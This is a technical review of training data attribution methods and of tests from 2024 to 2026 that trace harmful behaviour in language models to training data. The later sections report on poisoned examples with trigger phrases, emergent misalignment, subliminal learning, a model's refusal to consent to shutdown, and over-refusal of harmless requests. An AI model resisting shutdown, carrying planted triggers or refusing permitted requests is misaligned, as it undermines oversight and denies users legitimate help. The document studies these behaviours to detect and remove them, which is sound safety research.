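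| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.19 (100 models, 2,920 min) | 0.14 (30,000 models, 525,000 min) | 0.04 (20 models, over 100,000 min) |

Datamodels can outperform TRAK when fitted to more training runs. The comparison also used a weak version of influence functions, which covered only the last layer of each network and relied on the LiSSA solver. LiSSA diverged or ran out of memory when the team included more layers. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about influence functions with EK-FAC.

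TRAK and datamodels often rank individual training examples differently, despite similar scores for predicting the effect of retraining. On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between their attribution scores was only 0.26, even when TRAK used 100 models and the comparison included only training images with nonzero datamodel weight. Some of the disagreement must be noise in both estimates. Still, a method can predict the effect of removing half the data fairly well without ranking single documents reliably, and safety investigators usually want to find single documents.

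Judging attribution by reading the retrieved texts can be misleading, because a text that supports an answer didn't necessarily cause it. Park and colleagues showed this by fine-tuning mT5-small, a language model of 300 million parameters, on short texts that state facts, then searching for the texts behind its correct answers. BM25, a keyword search method, was much better than TRAK at finding texts that state the fact in question. But removing TRAK's choices and retraining reduced accuracy on those facts by 34 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for BM25's choices and 12 per cent for the texts that the benchmark lists as stating the fact. The model may have combined several other texts or learned from sentences of a similar form.

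### How Source follows the training run

Like ordinary influence functions, TRAK works from the finished model and assumes that training reached a minimum. Unrolling drops this assumption by following an example's effect through the training steps. In a model with one parameter, learning rate η and loss curvature h, an example used at one step shifts the parameter slightly. Each later step multiplies this shift by 1 − ηh, as gradient descent pulls the parameter back towards the minimum. The example's total effect is the sum of what remains of its shifts from every step.

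For a neural network, exact unrolling requires the parameters from every step of training. Bae and his co-authors knew of no one who had done this for a model with more than 300,000 parameters. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of their conference paper, describes an alternative called Source that needs only a few saved checkpoints. Source divides training into segments and treats the learning rate, the average gradient and the average Hessian as constant within each one.

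With those quantities constant, the shifts form a geometric series. If the example's gradient is g and the segment has K steps, the total is

ηg [1 + (1 − ηh) + (1 − ηh)² + …] = g [1 − (1 − ηh)ᴷ] / h ≈ g [1 − exp(−ηKh)] / h.

An undamped influence function would have g/h. The table compares the number that multiplies g in each case, for a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps.

| Curvature h | Source | Undamped inverse, 1/h | Damped inverse, 1/(h + 0.1) |
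|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 6.3 | 10 | 5.0 |
| 0.01 | 9.5 | 100 | 9.1 |

In the flattest direction, the undamped formula overestimates the effect about tenfold. It gives the parameter's full shift to its new minimum, but 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 can move the parameter by at most 10 times the gradient. The damped inverse comes close to Source when the damping is 1/(ηK), or 0.1 here. Practitioners had chosen the damping by hand. Bae derived a value from the learning rate and the number of steps, which makes damping an approximate correction for the limited length of training.

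Later training can also erase what an example taught the model. Source handles this by multiplying the effect from each segment by exp(−ηKH) for every segment that follows, where H is that later segment's average Hessian. With three segments, the term H⁻¹∇L(z, θ₀) in the influence formula becomes

S₃S₂r₁ + S₃r₂ + r₃,

where r is the effect that arises within a segment and S is the fraction of earlier effects that survives it. A second stage of 100 steps at a rate of 0.1 leaves about 90 per cent of an earlier shift in a direction of curvature 0.01, but only 0.005 per cent where the curvature is 1.

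This makes it possible to ask how a document from pretraining affects a model after fine-tuning. The 2023 study of large language models couldn't do this, which was its most serious limit. But Source has not overcome that limit in practice. Bae and colleagues warn that gradients and curvature may change drastically while a large transformer is pretraining, which would make treating them as constant a poor approximation. Using more segments would help, but it would take more computation.

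### How well Source predicts retraining

Bae and colleagues trained a three-layer network on about a tenth of FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. They compared Source with several other methods, including TracIn, which adds up gradient similarities over checkpoints and ignores curvature. The linear datamodeling scores were as follows.

| Method | One model | Ten models |
|---|---|---|
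| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| EK-FAC influence functions | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Source, faster version | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Source | 0.46 | 0.53 |

Source with one model did about as well as EK-FAC influence functions averaged over ten models. It also had the highest single-model score on the other tasks, which included fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 120 million parameters. With ten models, Source scored highest on every task except CIFAR-10, where it was still better than the other methods at identifying training images whose removal would make the network misclassify a test image.

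Source's advantage was larger in the two situations that motivated the method. To test unfinished training, Bae and colleagues gave 30 per cent of the FashionMNIST images random labels and stopped training after three passes through the data. Influence functions did worse than TracIn, and Source did best. The same pattern appeared in linear regression stopped early, where the gap between Source and influence functions narrowed as training went on. Linear regression doesn't have the many separate minima of a neural network, so unfinished training alone is enough to make influence functions less accurate.

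To test Source on training in two stages, Bae and colleagues first trained a network on digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, then on digits rotated by 30 degrees. The task was to predict how first-stage images affected the final network's behaviour on second-stage digits. They ran a similar test that began with photos, cartoons and sketches and ended with paintings. TRAK and influence functions cannot separate the stages, so the team merged the two datasets for those methods. They reported that Source with a single model typically beat the ten-model versions of the other methods in these harder settings. Both two-stage tests used image classifiers, which are very different from chat assistants.

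The damping settings probably gave Source an advantage in the comparison. The influence functions were run with a damping value of 10⁻⁸, close to none, to match TRAK's set-up, whereas Source has a sensible amount built in. Some of its lead may therefore come from better damping and not from following the training run. Source with a single segment, which is nearly an influence function with the right damping, was already effective, although more segments usually improved the score.

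Every method's score fell sharply when the subsets left out only one example. Influence functions did not have this problem on linear and logistic regression when Bae and colleagues computed the exact optimum, which removes the randomness of training. The drop in neural networks is therefore probably largely due to noise in the retrained models, and it does not settle how accurate any of these methods is for a single document.

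### More accurate solvers

Bae's 2022 paper attributed most of the mismatch between influence functions and retraining to the fact that they measure different things. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) shows that the quality of the solver also matters a great deal. EK-FAC is fast, but its simplifying assumptions leave an error that more computing time cannot reduce. LiSSA can get arbitrarily close to the right answer, but may need thousands of iterations. The paper combines the two in ASTRA, which starts from EK-FAC's answer, measures the remaining error with the actual Gauss-Newton Hessian, and uses EK-FAC again to correct it.

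Suppose the true curvature is 4 and EK-FAC's estimate is 5. The correct inverse is 0.25, but the estimate gives a first answer of 0.2. Multiplying 0.2 by the true curvature gives 0.8 instead of 1, an error of 0.2. Dividing this error by 5 gives a correction of 0.04, which is added to the first answer to get 0.24. The next round gives 0.248.

In the experiments, ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 iterations. The biggest gain was for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, where it raised the score of influence functions averaged over several models from 0.25 to 0.6. EK-FAC needs extra assumptions for convolutional layers, which would explain its low score there. On many tasks, influence functions computed with ASTRA scored around 0.5 with one model. Since they still assumed a finished, converged model, much of their earlier weakness in these tests came from the approximate inverse. ASTRA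 also improved Source in most settings.

The researchers also found that flat directions, where curvature is low, contribute a lot to accuracy. When they kept only the steeper directions on MNIST and FashionMNIST, scores fell considerably. Stopping LiSSA early has a similar effect, because it adds hidden damping equal to one divided by the product of the solver's step size and its number of iterations. Source gives the same formula for stopping training early.

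Source and MAGIC (2025) belong to a growing family of methods that differentiate through training. The methods differ in what they approximate.

### Cost and access

Source requires gradients and an EK-FAC fit at every checkpoint, so with six checkpoints it takes about six times as much compute as EK-FAC influence functions. The faster version first averages the parameters within each segment, so with three segments it takes three times as much. ASTRA adds a few hundred iterations per query. This is a small addition when each query requires its own search through the whole training set, but a more significant one when many queries share one search.

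TRAK uses gradient projection to store a compressed gradient for each training example, so a new query doesn't require another pass through the data. At 4,000 four-byte numbers per example, 10 million training sequences would take up 160 gigabytes. Sang Keun Choe, Bae and others developed a related projection method, LoGra, for large language models in 2024. The finding about flat directions matters for these methods because a projection that keeps only the steepest directions would discard information that the estimates need.

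The methods also differ in the access they require. Anyone with the final weights and the training data can compute an influence function, and Bae's public code library, Kronfluence, provides the EK-FAC version. Source also requires intermediate checkpoints, the learning rates, the number of steps and details of the optimiser. Developers can save all of these, but an outside investigator may have none of them. In that case, Bae and colleagues recommend influence functions or TRAK. TRAK works best with several trained models, although checkpoints from fewer training runs can partly replace them. On CIFAR-10, TRAK scored 0.33 with 100 checkpoints from five runs, against 0.36 with 100 separate runs.

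The last column of the table shows how far the tests against retraining lag behind the use of these methods.

| Method | What it estimates | Trained models needed | Main cost | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datamodels | Average output after training on a subset | Thousands to 300,000 | The trainings | BERT-base |
| TRAK | The same, through a linearised model | About 5 to 100 | The trainings, plus one set of gradients per model | mT5-small, 300 million parameters |
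| EK-FAC influence functions | Response of the final model to a small change in weight | 1 | One curvature fit and a pass over the training data | 52 billion parameters, without retraining; GPT-2, 120 million, with it |
| Source | Average effect of an example over the training run | 1, with about six checkpoints | About six times EK-FAC influence functions | GPT-2, 120 million parameters |
| Influence functions with ASTRA | As for EK-FAC, with less solver error | 1 | EK-FAC plus a few hundred iterations per query | GPT-2 |

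## Finding the training data behind harmful behaviour: tests from 2024 to 2026

In mid-2024, Bae, Deric Cheng, Justin Bullock and David Kristofferson assessed what attribution could do for AI safety if it worked well on the largest models. Their report, *Training Data Attribution (TDA)* (Cheng, Bae and colleagues, 2024), began as research for the Future of Life Foundation, an organisation concerned with large-scale risks, and appeared in January 2025. They concluded that the main benefit for reducing AI risk would be technical. Attribution could show, for example, whether a model's replies depend on training text about deception or power-seeking. They called attribution a sister branch of mechanistic interpretability and expected the two to be about equally valuable.

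They expected less from attribution's wider social effects. It might reduce false claims, help auditors inspect training data and let developers pay the people whose work a model uses, but they did not think this would reduce large-scale risks much. They also warned that developers could use attribution to choose better data and so build smaller, more efficient models. This could speed up AI development and increase risk in the short to medium term, although they thought the benefits for alignment would probably outweigh this in the long run.

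Cheng and colleagues estimated that efficient and accurate attribution on frontier models was two to five years away. The most feasible route was to store a compressed gradient of about 16,000 numbers for every training sequence. They estimated that 60 billion sequences would take about 1 petabyte of storage, or one byte per number. Accuracy was harder to predict because nobody had measured how much compression reduces it at that scale. The two-year mark passed in mid-2026, but the retraining tests described below still use models of 9 billion parameters or fewer.

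Outsiders may never get to use such a tool. Attribution returns training examples, and laboratories keep their training data private to protect their competitive advantage, licensed material, users' privacy and their legal position. The four authors thought governments were very unlikely to force laboratories to give the public access. Laboratories might instead return only public documents, or name a source without showing its text. The authors expected attribution to reach fine-tuned models first, because fine-tuning uses far fewer examples and developers may be more willing to disclose them.

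### A negative result on fine-tuned models

All of this depended on accurate attribution. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded that influence functions perform poorly in most settings. They fine-tuned two chat models, Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network. They then computed influence with the LiSSA solver, with a faster approximation called DataInf, and with plain gradient similarity. For comparison, they ranked training examples by how similar the model's internal representation of each one was to its representation of the query.

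The three tasks were finding the harmful examples behind a harmful reply, matching a query to training examples of the same class, and finding poisoned examples that contain the same trigger phrase as the query. The table gives the percentage of queries whose top-ranked example came from the expected group. Each range covers both models and, for influence, all three methods.

| Task | Influence | Representation similarity |
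|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, 50% of the data | 82.5–95.0 | 97.5–100 |
| Harmful examples, 8% of the data | 0.1–21.2 | 96.0–97.7 |
| Emotions, five classes | 26.7–43.8 | 88.5–92.2 |
| Grammar exercises, ten classes | 14.0–54.1 | 100 |
| Arithmetic problems, ten classes | 94.0–99.0 | 100 |
| Poisoned examples, one trigger | 72.0–82.0 | 100 |
| Poisoned examples, five triggers | 16.3–42.6 | 95.7–100 |

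When 8 per cent of the examples were harmful, every influence method did worse on Llama2 than picking at random, which would have been right 8 per cent of the time. For a reply about insider trading, two of them ranked an explanation of linear regression first. Such consistent errors suggest a bias towards certain harmless examples, perhaps those with large gradients, and not just noise. Representation similarity did less well further down the list, and on Mistral its top-ranked examples included only 16 per cent of the harmful ones, compared with 10 or 11 per cent for the influence methods.

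The test also assumes that the examples from the expected group are the most influential. Li and colleagues did not check this by removing those examples and retraining. They did fine-tune models on the examples each method selected, and representation similarity selected more useful data on the emotion and grammar tasks. This measures what a model can learn from a set of examples, which may differ from what the original model learned from them.

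Li and colleagues gave three explanations for the poor results. The first is approximation error. When damping λ is large compared with the curvature, the damped inverse is nearly the same in every direction, and influence reduces to gradient similarity. With damping of 0.1, a direction of curvature 0.001 gets a multiplier of 9.9, close to the 10 for a flat direction. A direction of curvature 10 gets only 0.1, so the problem depends on the size of the damping relative to the curvature. The second explanation is uncertain convergence. Accuracy varied erratically from one checkpoint to the next, which fits Bae's account of unfinished training.

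Their most fundamental objection is that a change in parameters need not correspond to a change in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama2 on harmless data moved its parameters a distance of 0.13 and hardly changed how often it complied with harmful requests. Fine-tuning on harmful data moved them the same distance and raised compliance by 91 percentage points. However, this compares only the size of the movements. The influence formula multiplies the movement by the query's gradient, so movements of the same size but in different directions can have very different effects. A better version of the objection is that the formula predicts the probability of one particular completion, which may be a poor measure of a broad behaviour such as compliance.

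The scores apply only indirectly to Grosse, Bae and colleagues' 2023 study, because Li and colleagues' main experiments did not include EK-FAC and traced behaviour to small fine-tuning sets, not to pretraining data. The 2023 study also set damping to a tenth of the average curvature in each layer, which makes the first problem less likely. The concerns about convergence and about using one completion to represent a behaviour still apply.

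When an attribution method disagrees with representation similarity, that does not show which of the two is wrong. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. Agreement was low between methods based on gradients, those based on internal representations and those based on shared words. Even methods of the same type agreed only moderately on the full ranking.

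### Whether top-ranked pretraining text has the right property

In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues published a controlled test on pretraining. They removed every sentence they could find with a particular property from a corpus, then trained one model on the full corpus and another on what remained. They kept only the queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong, so the removed sentences must have mattered. They checked whether the removed sentences appeared among the ten most influential.

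The models resembled GPT-2 and trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. Each query came with a wrong version, such as "the boy hurt herself" for "the boy hurt himself". The team ranked sentences by their influence on the right version minus their influence on the wrong one. The best results for the largest training set were as follows:

| Property | Top ten with the property |
|---|---|
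| "There are" with a suitable quantifier | 86% |
| Word order in "which" questions | up to 51% |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negative | up to 51% |
| Reflexives such as "himself" | 30% |
| Facts linking two named things | 35%, or 26% with Wikipedia as the corpus |

K-FAC, the method that EK-FAC refines, did best on all four grammatical properties. TrackStar, which uses a different approximation to the curvature, did slightly better than K-FAC on facts, and plain gradient similarity was the weakest. Keyword search found reflexives perfectly but did worse than the best attribution method on most other properties. The amount of training data made little difference except for reflexives, where precision was much higher for models trained on less data.

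Many sentences without the property were still relevant, as "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts, 66 per cent of the sentences in the Wikipedia model's top ten under K-FAC mentioned only one of the two things, such as Paris without France, and 19 per cent mentioned both. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23", which probably ranked highly because the team scaled all gradients to the same length, giving each word in a short text more weight.

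This affects how much anyone can infer from a list of top-ranked documents. Ruis and colleagues (2025) applied EK-FAC to models of 7 and 35 billion parameters and concluded that the models answer reasoning questions by drawing on documents that demonstrate a procedure. Sindlinger and colleagues report that, for factual questions, the Ruis team found a supporting document among the top 500 in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases. The Ruis team's conclusion about reasoning is plausible, since a worked solution can teach a method without containing the answer. But such documents also share numbers, symbols and layout with the query, and nobody has retrained a 35-billion-parameter model without them to see whether it reasons worse.

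The same caution applies to the science fiction linked to the shutdown query. Subtracting each text's influence on a reply that consents to shutdown might help isolate its influence on the refusal. In the controlled test, ranking by influence on the correct version alone worked about as well as subtraction for some properties, but not for reflexives or words such as "anymore".

### Removing planted examples

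People investigating unwanted behaviour usually care about a general trait rather than the exact wording of one reply. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) therefore represent a trait such as "evil" as a direction v in the model's internal activations. In the influence function, they replace the gradient of the query's loss with the gradient of the activation along v. The rest of the calculation, including EK-FAC, stays the same.

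Kowal and colleagues tested ordinary influence functions and Concept Influence on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave more widely. They used four datasets, each half harmless and half bad. The bad half contained misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in mathematics, depending on the dataset. They ranked the examples, removed those with the highest or lowest scores, retrained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, and had a language model rate the resulting traits. Removing the top-ranked examples substantially reduced the trait in every setting. Both methods worked, but Concept Influence worked better. Training on only the top 10 to 20 per cent could produce a more "evil" model than training on the whole mixture.

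A much simpler method, which scores each example by its own activation along v, was often competitive. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, while influence functions took about 1,160, not counting the EK-FAC fit. It sometimes failed on the mathematical mistakes, whose text has little to do with evil. It did best on OpenAssistant, a real collection of human-written conversations. Training on the 5 per cent of examples it rated safest gave the same instruction-following score as training on the full dataset, and an "evil" score of 0.8 out of 100 instead of about 2.3. Both "evil" scores are low, so the safety improvement is modest.

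Bad examples made up half of each synthetic dataset, and influence functions had also done well at that proportion in Li and colleagues' test. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested a harder case in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*. They hid either 97 unsafe conversations from one source or 65 from another among about 41,600 ordinary ones. Their method uses gradient similarity without curvature.

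Tracing the harmful replies directly worked poorly, because most words in a long harmful reply are harmless. Pan and colleagues instead had a safety classifier pick out fewer than 200 suspect examples, checked these by hand and searched for others with similar gradients. For the first source, about half of the search's top 100 examples were unsafe, compared with 46 for Wildguard, the best of the classifiers. For the second source, Wildguard found slightly more unsafe examples than the search did.

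Retraining without the top 100 examples made the models safer than retraining without the examples Wildguard selected, but the tests were small. On the first source, harmful compliance by Llama-3-8B fell from 93 per cent to 87 per cent, against 90 per cent with Wildguard, so the two methods differed by one of the 30 test prompts. The gap was larger for Gemma-2-9B, at 67 per cent against 80 per cent. The method needs confirmed unsafe examples to start from, so it is best understood as a way to extend a classifier's findings.

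### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

When a behaviour comes from planted data, its cause is known, but a behaviour that a model acquires in ordinary fine-tuning may have thousands of small causes. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied such behaviours in four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. They mainly studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning examples and selected the top and bottom 2.5 per cent. Then they retrained the models after deleting those examples, doubling their weight or rewriting their responses, and made the same changes to random examples as a control.

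Deleting or upweighting the examples had unstable effects, sometimes opposite to those predicted, and other weights produced no consistent pattern. Rewriting the responses to abstain, or to answer when they should not, changed behaviour strongly in the intended direction, usually by much more than rewriting random examples did.

The team repeated the test for refusal of harmful requests in OLMo2-7B. The first two score columns measure safety on harmful requests, and XSTest measures whether the model answers harmless requests that look dangerous. Higher scores are better in every column. "Top" means the examples that should most encourage refusal.

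| Change | Examples | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.792 | 0.841 | 0.516 |
| Delete | Top | 0.784 | 0.825 | 0.472 |
| Delete | Random | 0.763 | 0.806 | 0.600 |
| Double the weight | Top | 0.779 | 0.816 | 0.536 |
| Double the weight | Random | 0.793 | 0.853 | 0.524 |
| Rewrite to refuse | Top | 0.880 | 0.859 | 0.252 |
| Rewrite to refuse | Random | 0.795 | 0.844 | 0.504 |
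| Rewrite to comply | Top | 0.334 | 0.416 | 0.252 |
| Rewrite to comply | Random | 0.346 | 0.631 | 0.444 |

Deleting the examples that supposedly taught refusal reduced safety less than deleting random ones. Rewriting the selected examples' responses as refusals improved safety, but the model also refused many harmless requests, which halved its XSTest score. When the rewritten responses instead complied with harmful requests, the choice of examples mattered a great deal on HarmBench but hardly at all on WildJailbreak.

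Luo and colleagues conclude that influence functions identify useful places to intervene even when reweighting does little. This helps developers who want to change a model. But rewriting examples gives the model new material to learn from, so its success does not show that the original examples caused the original behaviour. Deletion tests this more directly, and here it provided almost no evidence that they did. Other examples may have produced the same behaviour, in which case removing 2.5 per cent would make little difference even if the ranking were right.

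### When reading the text is enough

An LLM judge may work better than attribution when the harm is obvious from the text. The judge is a language model that scores every training example against a description of the behaviour. If half of a fine-tuning set is risky financial advice, a judge can find nearly all of it, and removing the examples it flags can eliminate the resulting misalignment. In the same situation, removing the examples EK-FAC selects may do little better than removing examples at random. But a judge doesn't always use less compute, because it has to read the whole dataset again for each new behaviour, whereas one EK-FAC fit can be reused for all of them.

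Judges have more trouble with broad habits such as using bold type or presenting both sides of every question. Removing the examples that best display such a habit, whether a judge or EK-FAC chooses them, can have no more effect than removing random ones. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone can bring out the same habits. The model may have learned to act as an assistant earlier in training, with almost any fine-tuning drawing this out. If so, the responsible text would be in an earlier stage, which is the kind of case Source was designed for.

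Subliminal learning is even harder to trace to training data. A model can acquire a trait by training on another model's outputs, such as lists of numbers, even after a filter has removed every reference to the trait. This happens mainly when both models come from the same family, which suggests that the outputs contain traces specific to that family. A judge would find nothing objectionable in any single example. Gradients might reflect these traces, but if each example contributes only slightly, the examples at the top of a ranked list would still not stand out as the cause.

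### Pooling scores into topics

Researchers often add up the estimated influence of many documents on the same topic, partly because this reduces relative noise. Suppose each document has a true effect of 1, and each estimate has an independent random error of about 5. A single estimate is almost useless, but the total for 100 documents is 100 with an error of about 50. Adding estimates does not remove a bias they share, such as the high scores for short fragments in Sindlinger and colleagues' test.

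Topics are also easier to interpret. Kowal and colleagues note that a list of top examples does not show what made each one influential, and that readers may miss patterns or see the ones they expect. They grouped examples with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into recognisable features. For a reply recommending violent revenge, ordinary influence functions ranked features about legal terms, tax relief and food highly, while Concept Influence ranked features about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime highly. When they removed whole groups and retrained the model, the "evil" trait again changed more if the groups had been chosen with Concept Influence.

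Retraining a model without chosen pretraining data is too expensive, so some researchers check their results with unlearning, which is further training that suppresses what the model learned from that data. According to *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026), a capability-provenance study by Matlin and colleagues (2026) used targeted unlearning to distinguish the kinds of data that support social abilities from those that support technical ones. The paper also explains that this check is imperfect because suppressed behaviour can return after training on unrelated facts, and unlearning can damage related knowledge. *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers use the term "machine unlearning", adds that the influence of a set of documents can persist as general skills or habits, so a change in outputs does not prove that the influence has gone.

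### Behaviour learned by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own training data. It makes many attempts at a task, called rollouts, and training makes the more successful ones more likely. Removing one rollout would slightly change the model and therefore every rollout it produced afterwards. The standard influence formula assumes a fixed dataset, so it does not describe this process.

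Some attribution work aims to improve training. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) introduces I-PPO, which uses approximate attribution to filter rollouts before the model learns from them. This could make training more effective without explaining where a finished model's behaviour came from.

Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested whether attribution can explain a behaviour by planting one with a known cause in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. Much of the attribution methods' apparent success was unrelated to the behaviour. Ranking training steps by gradient size alone did 4.2 to 4.5 times better than chance, and matched or beat the best targeted method in two of three training runs. Once the behaviour was well established, the fluency of the text predicted it at least as well as any gradient method in the comparison.

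One signal did hold in all three runs. The gradient from the words that trigger the behaviour aligned with a target built from the places where the behaviour occurs. Nautiyal knew the trigger because it was part of the experiment, but someone investigating a deployed model would have to find it first.
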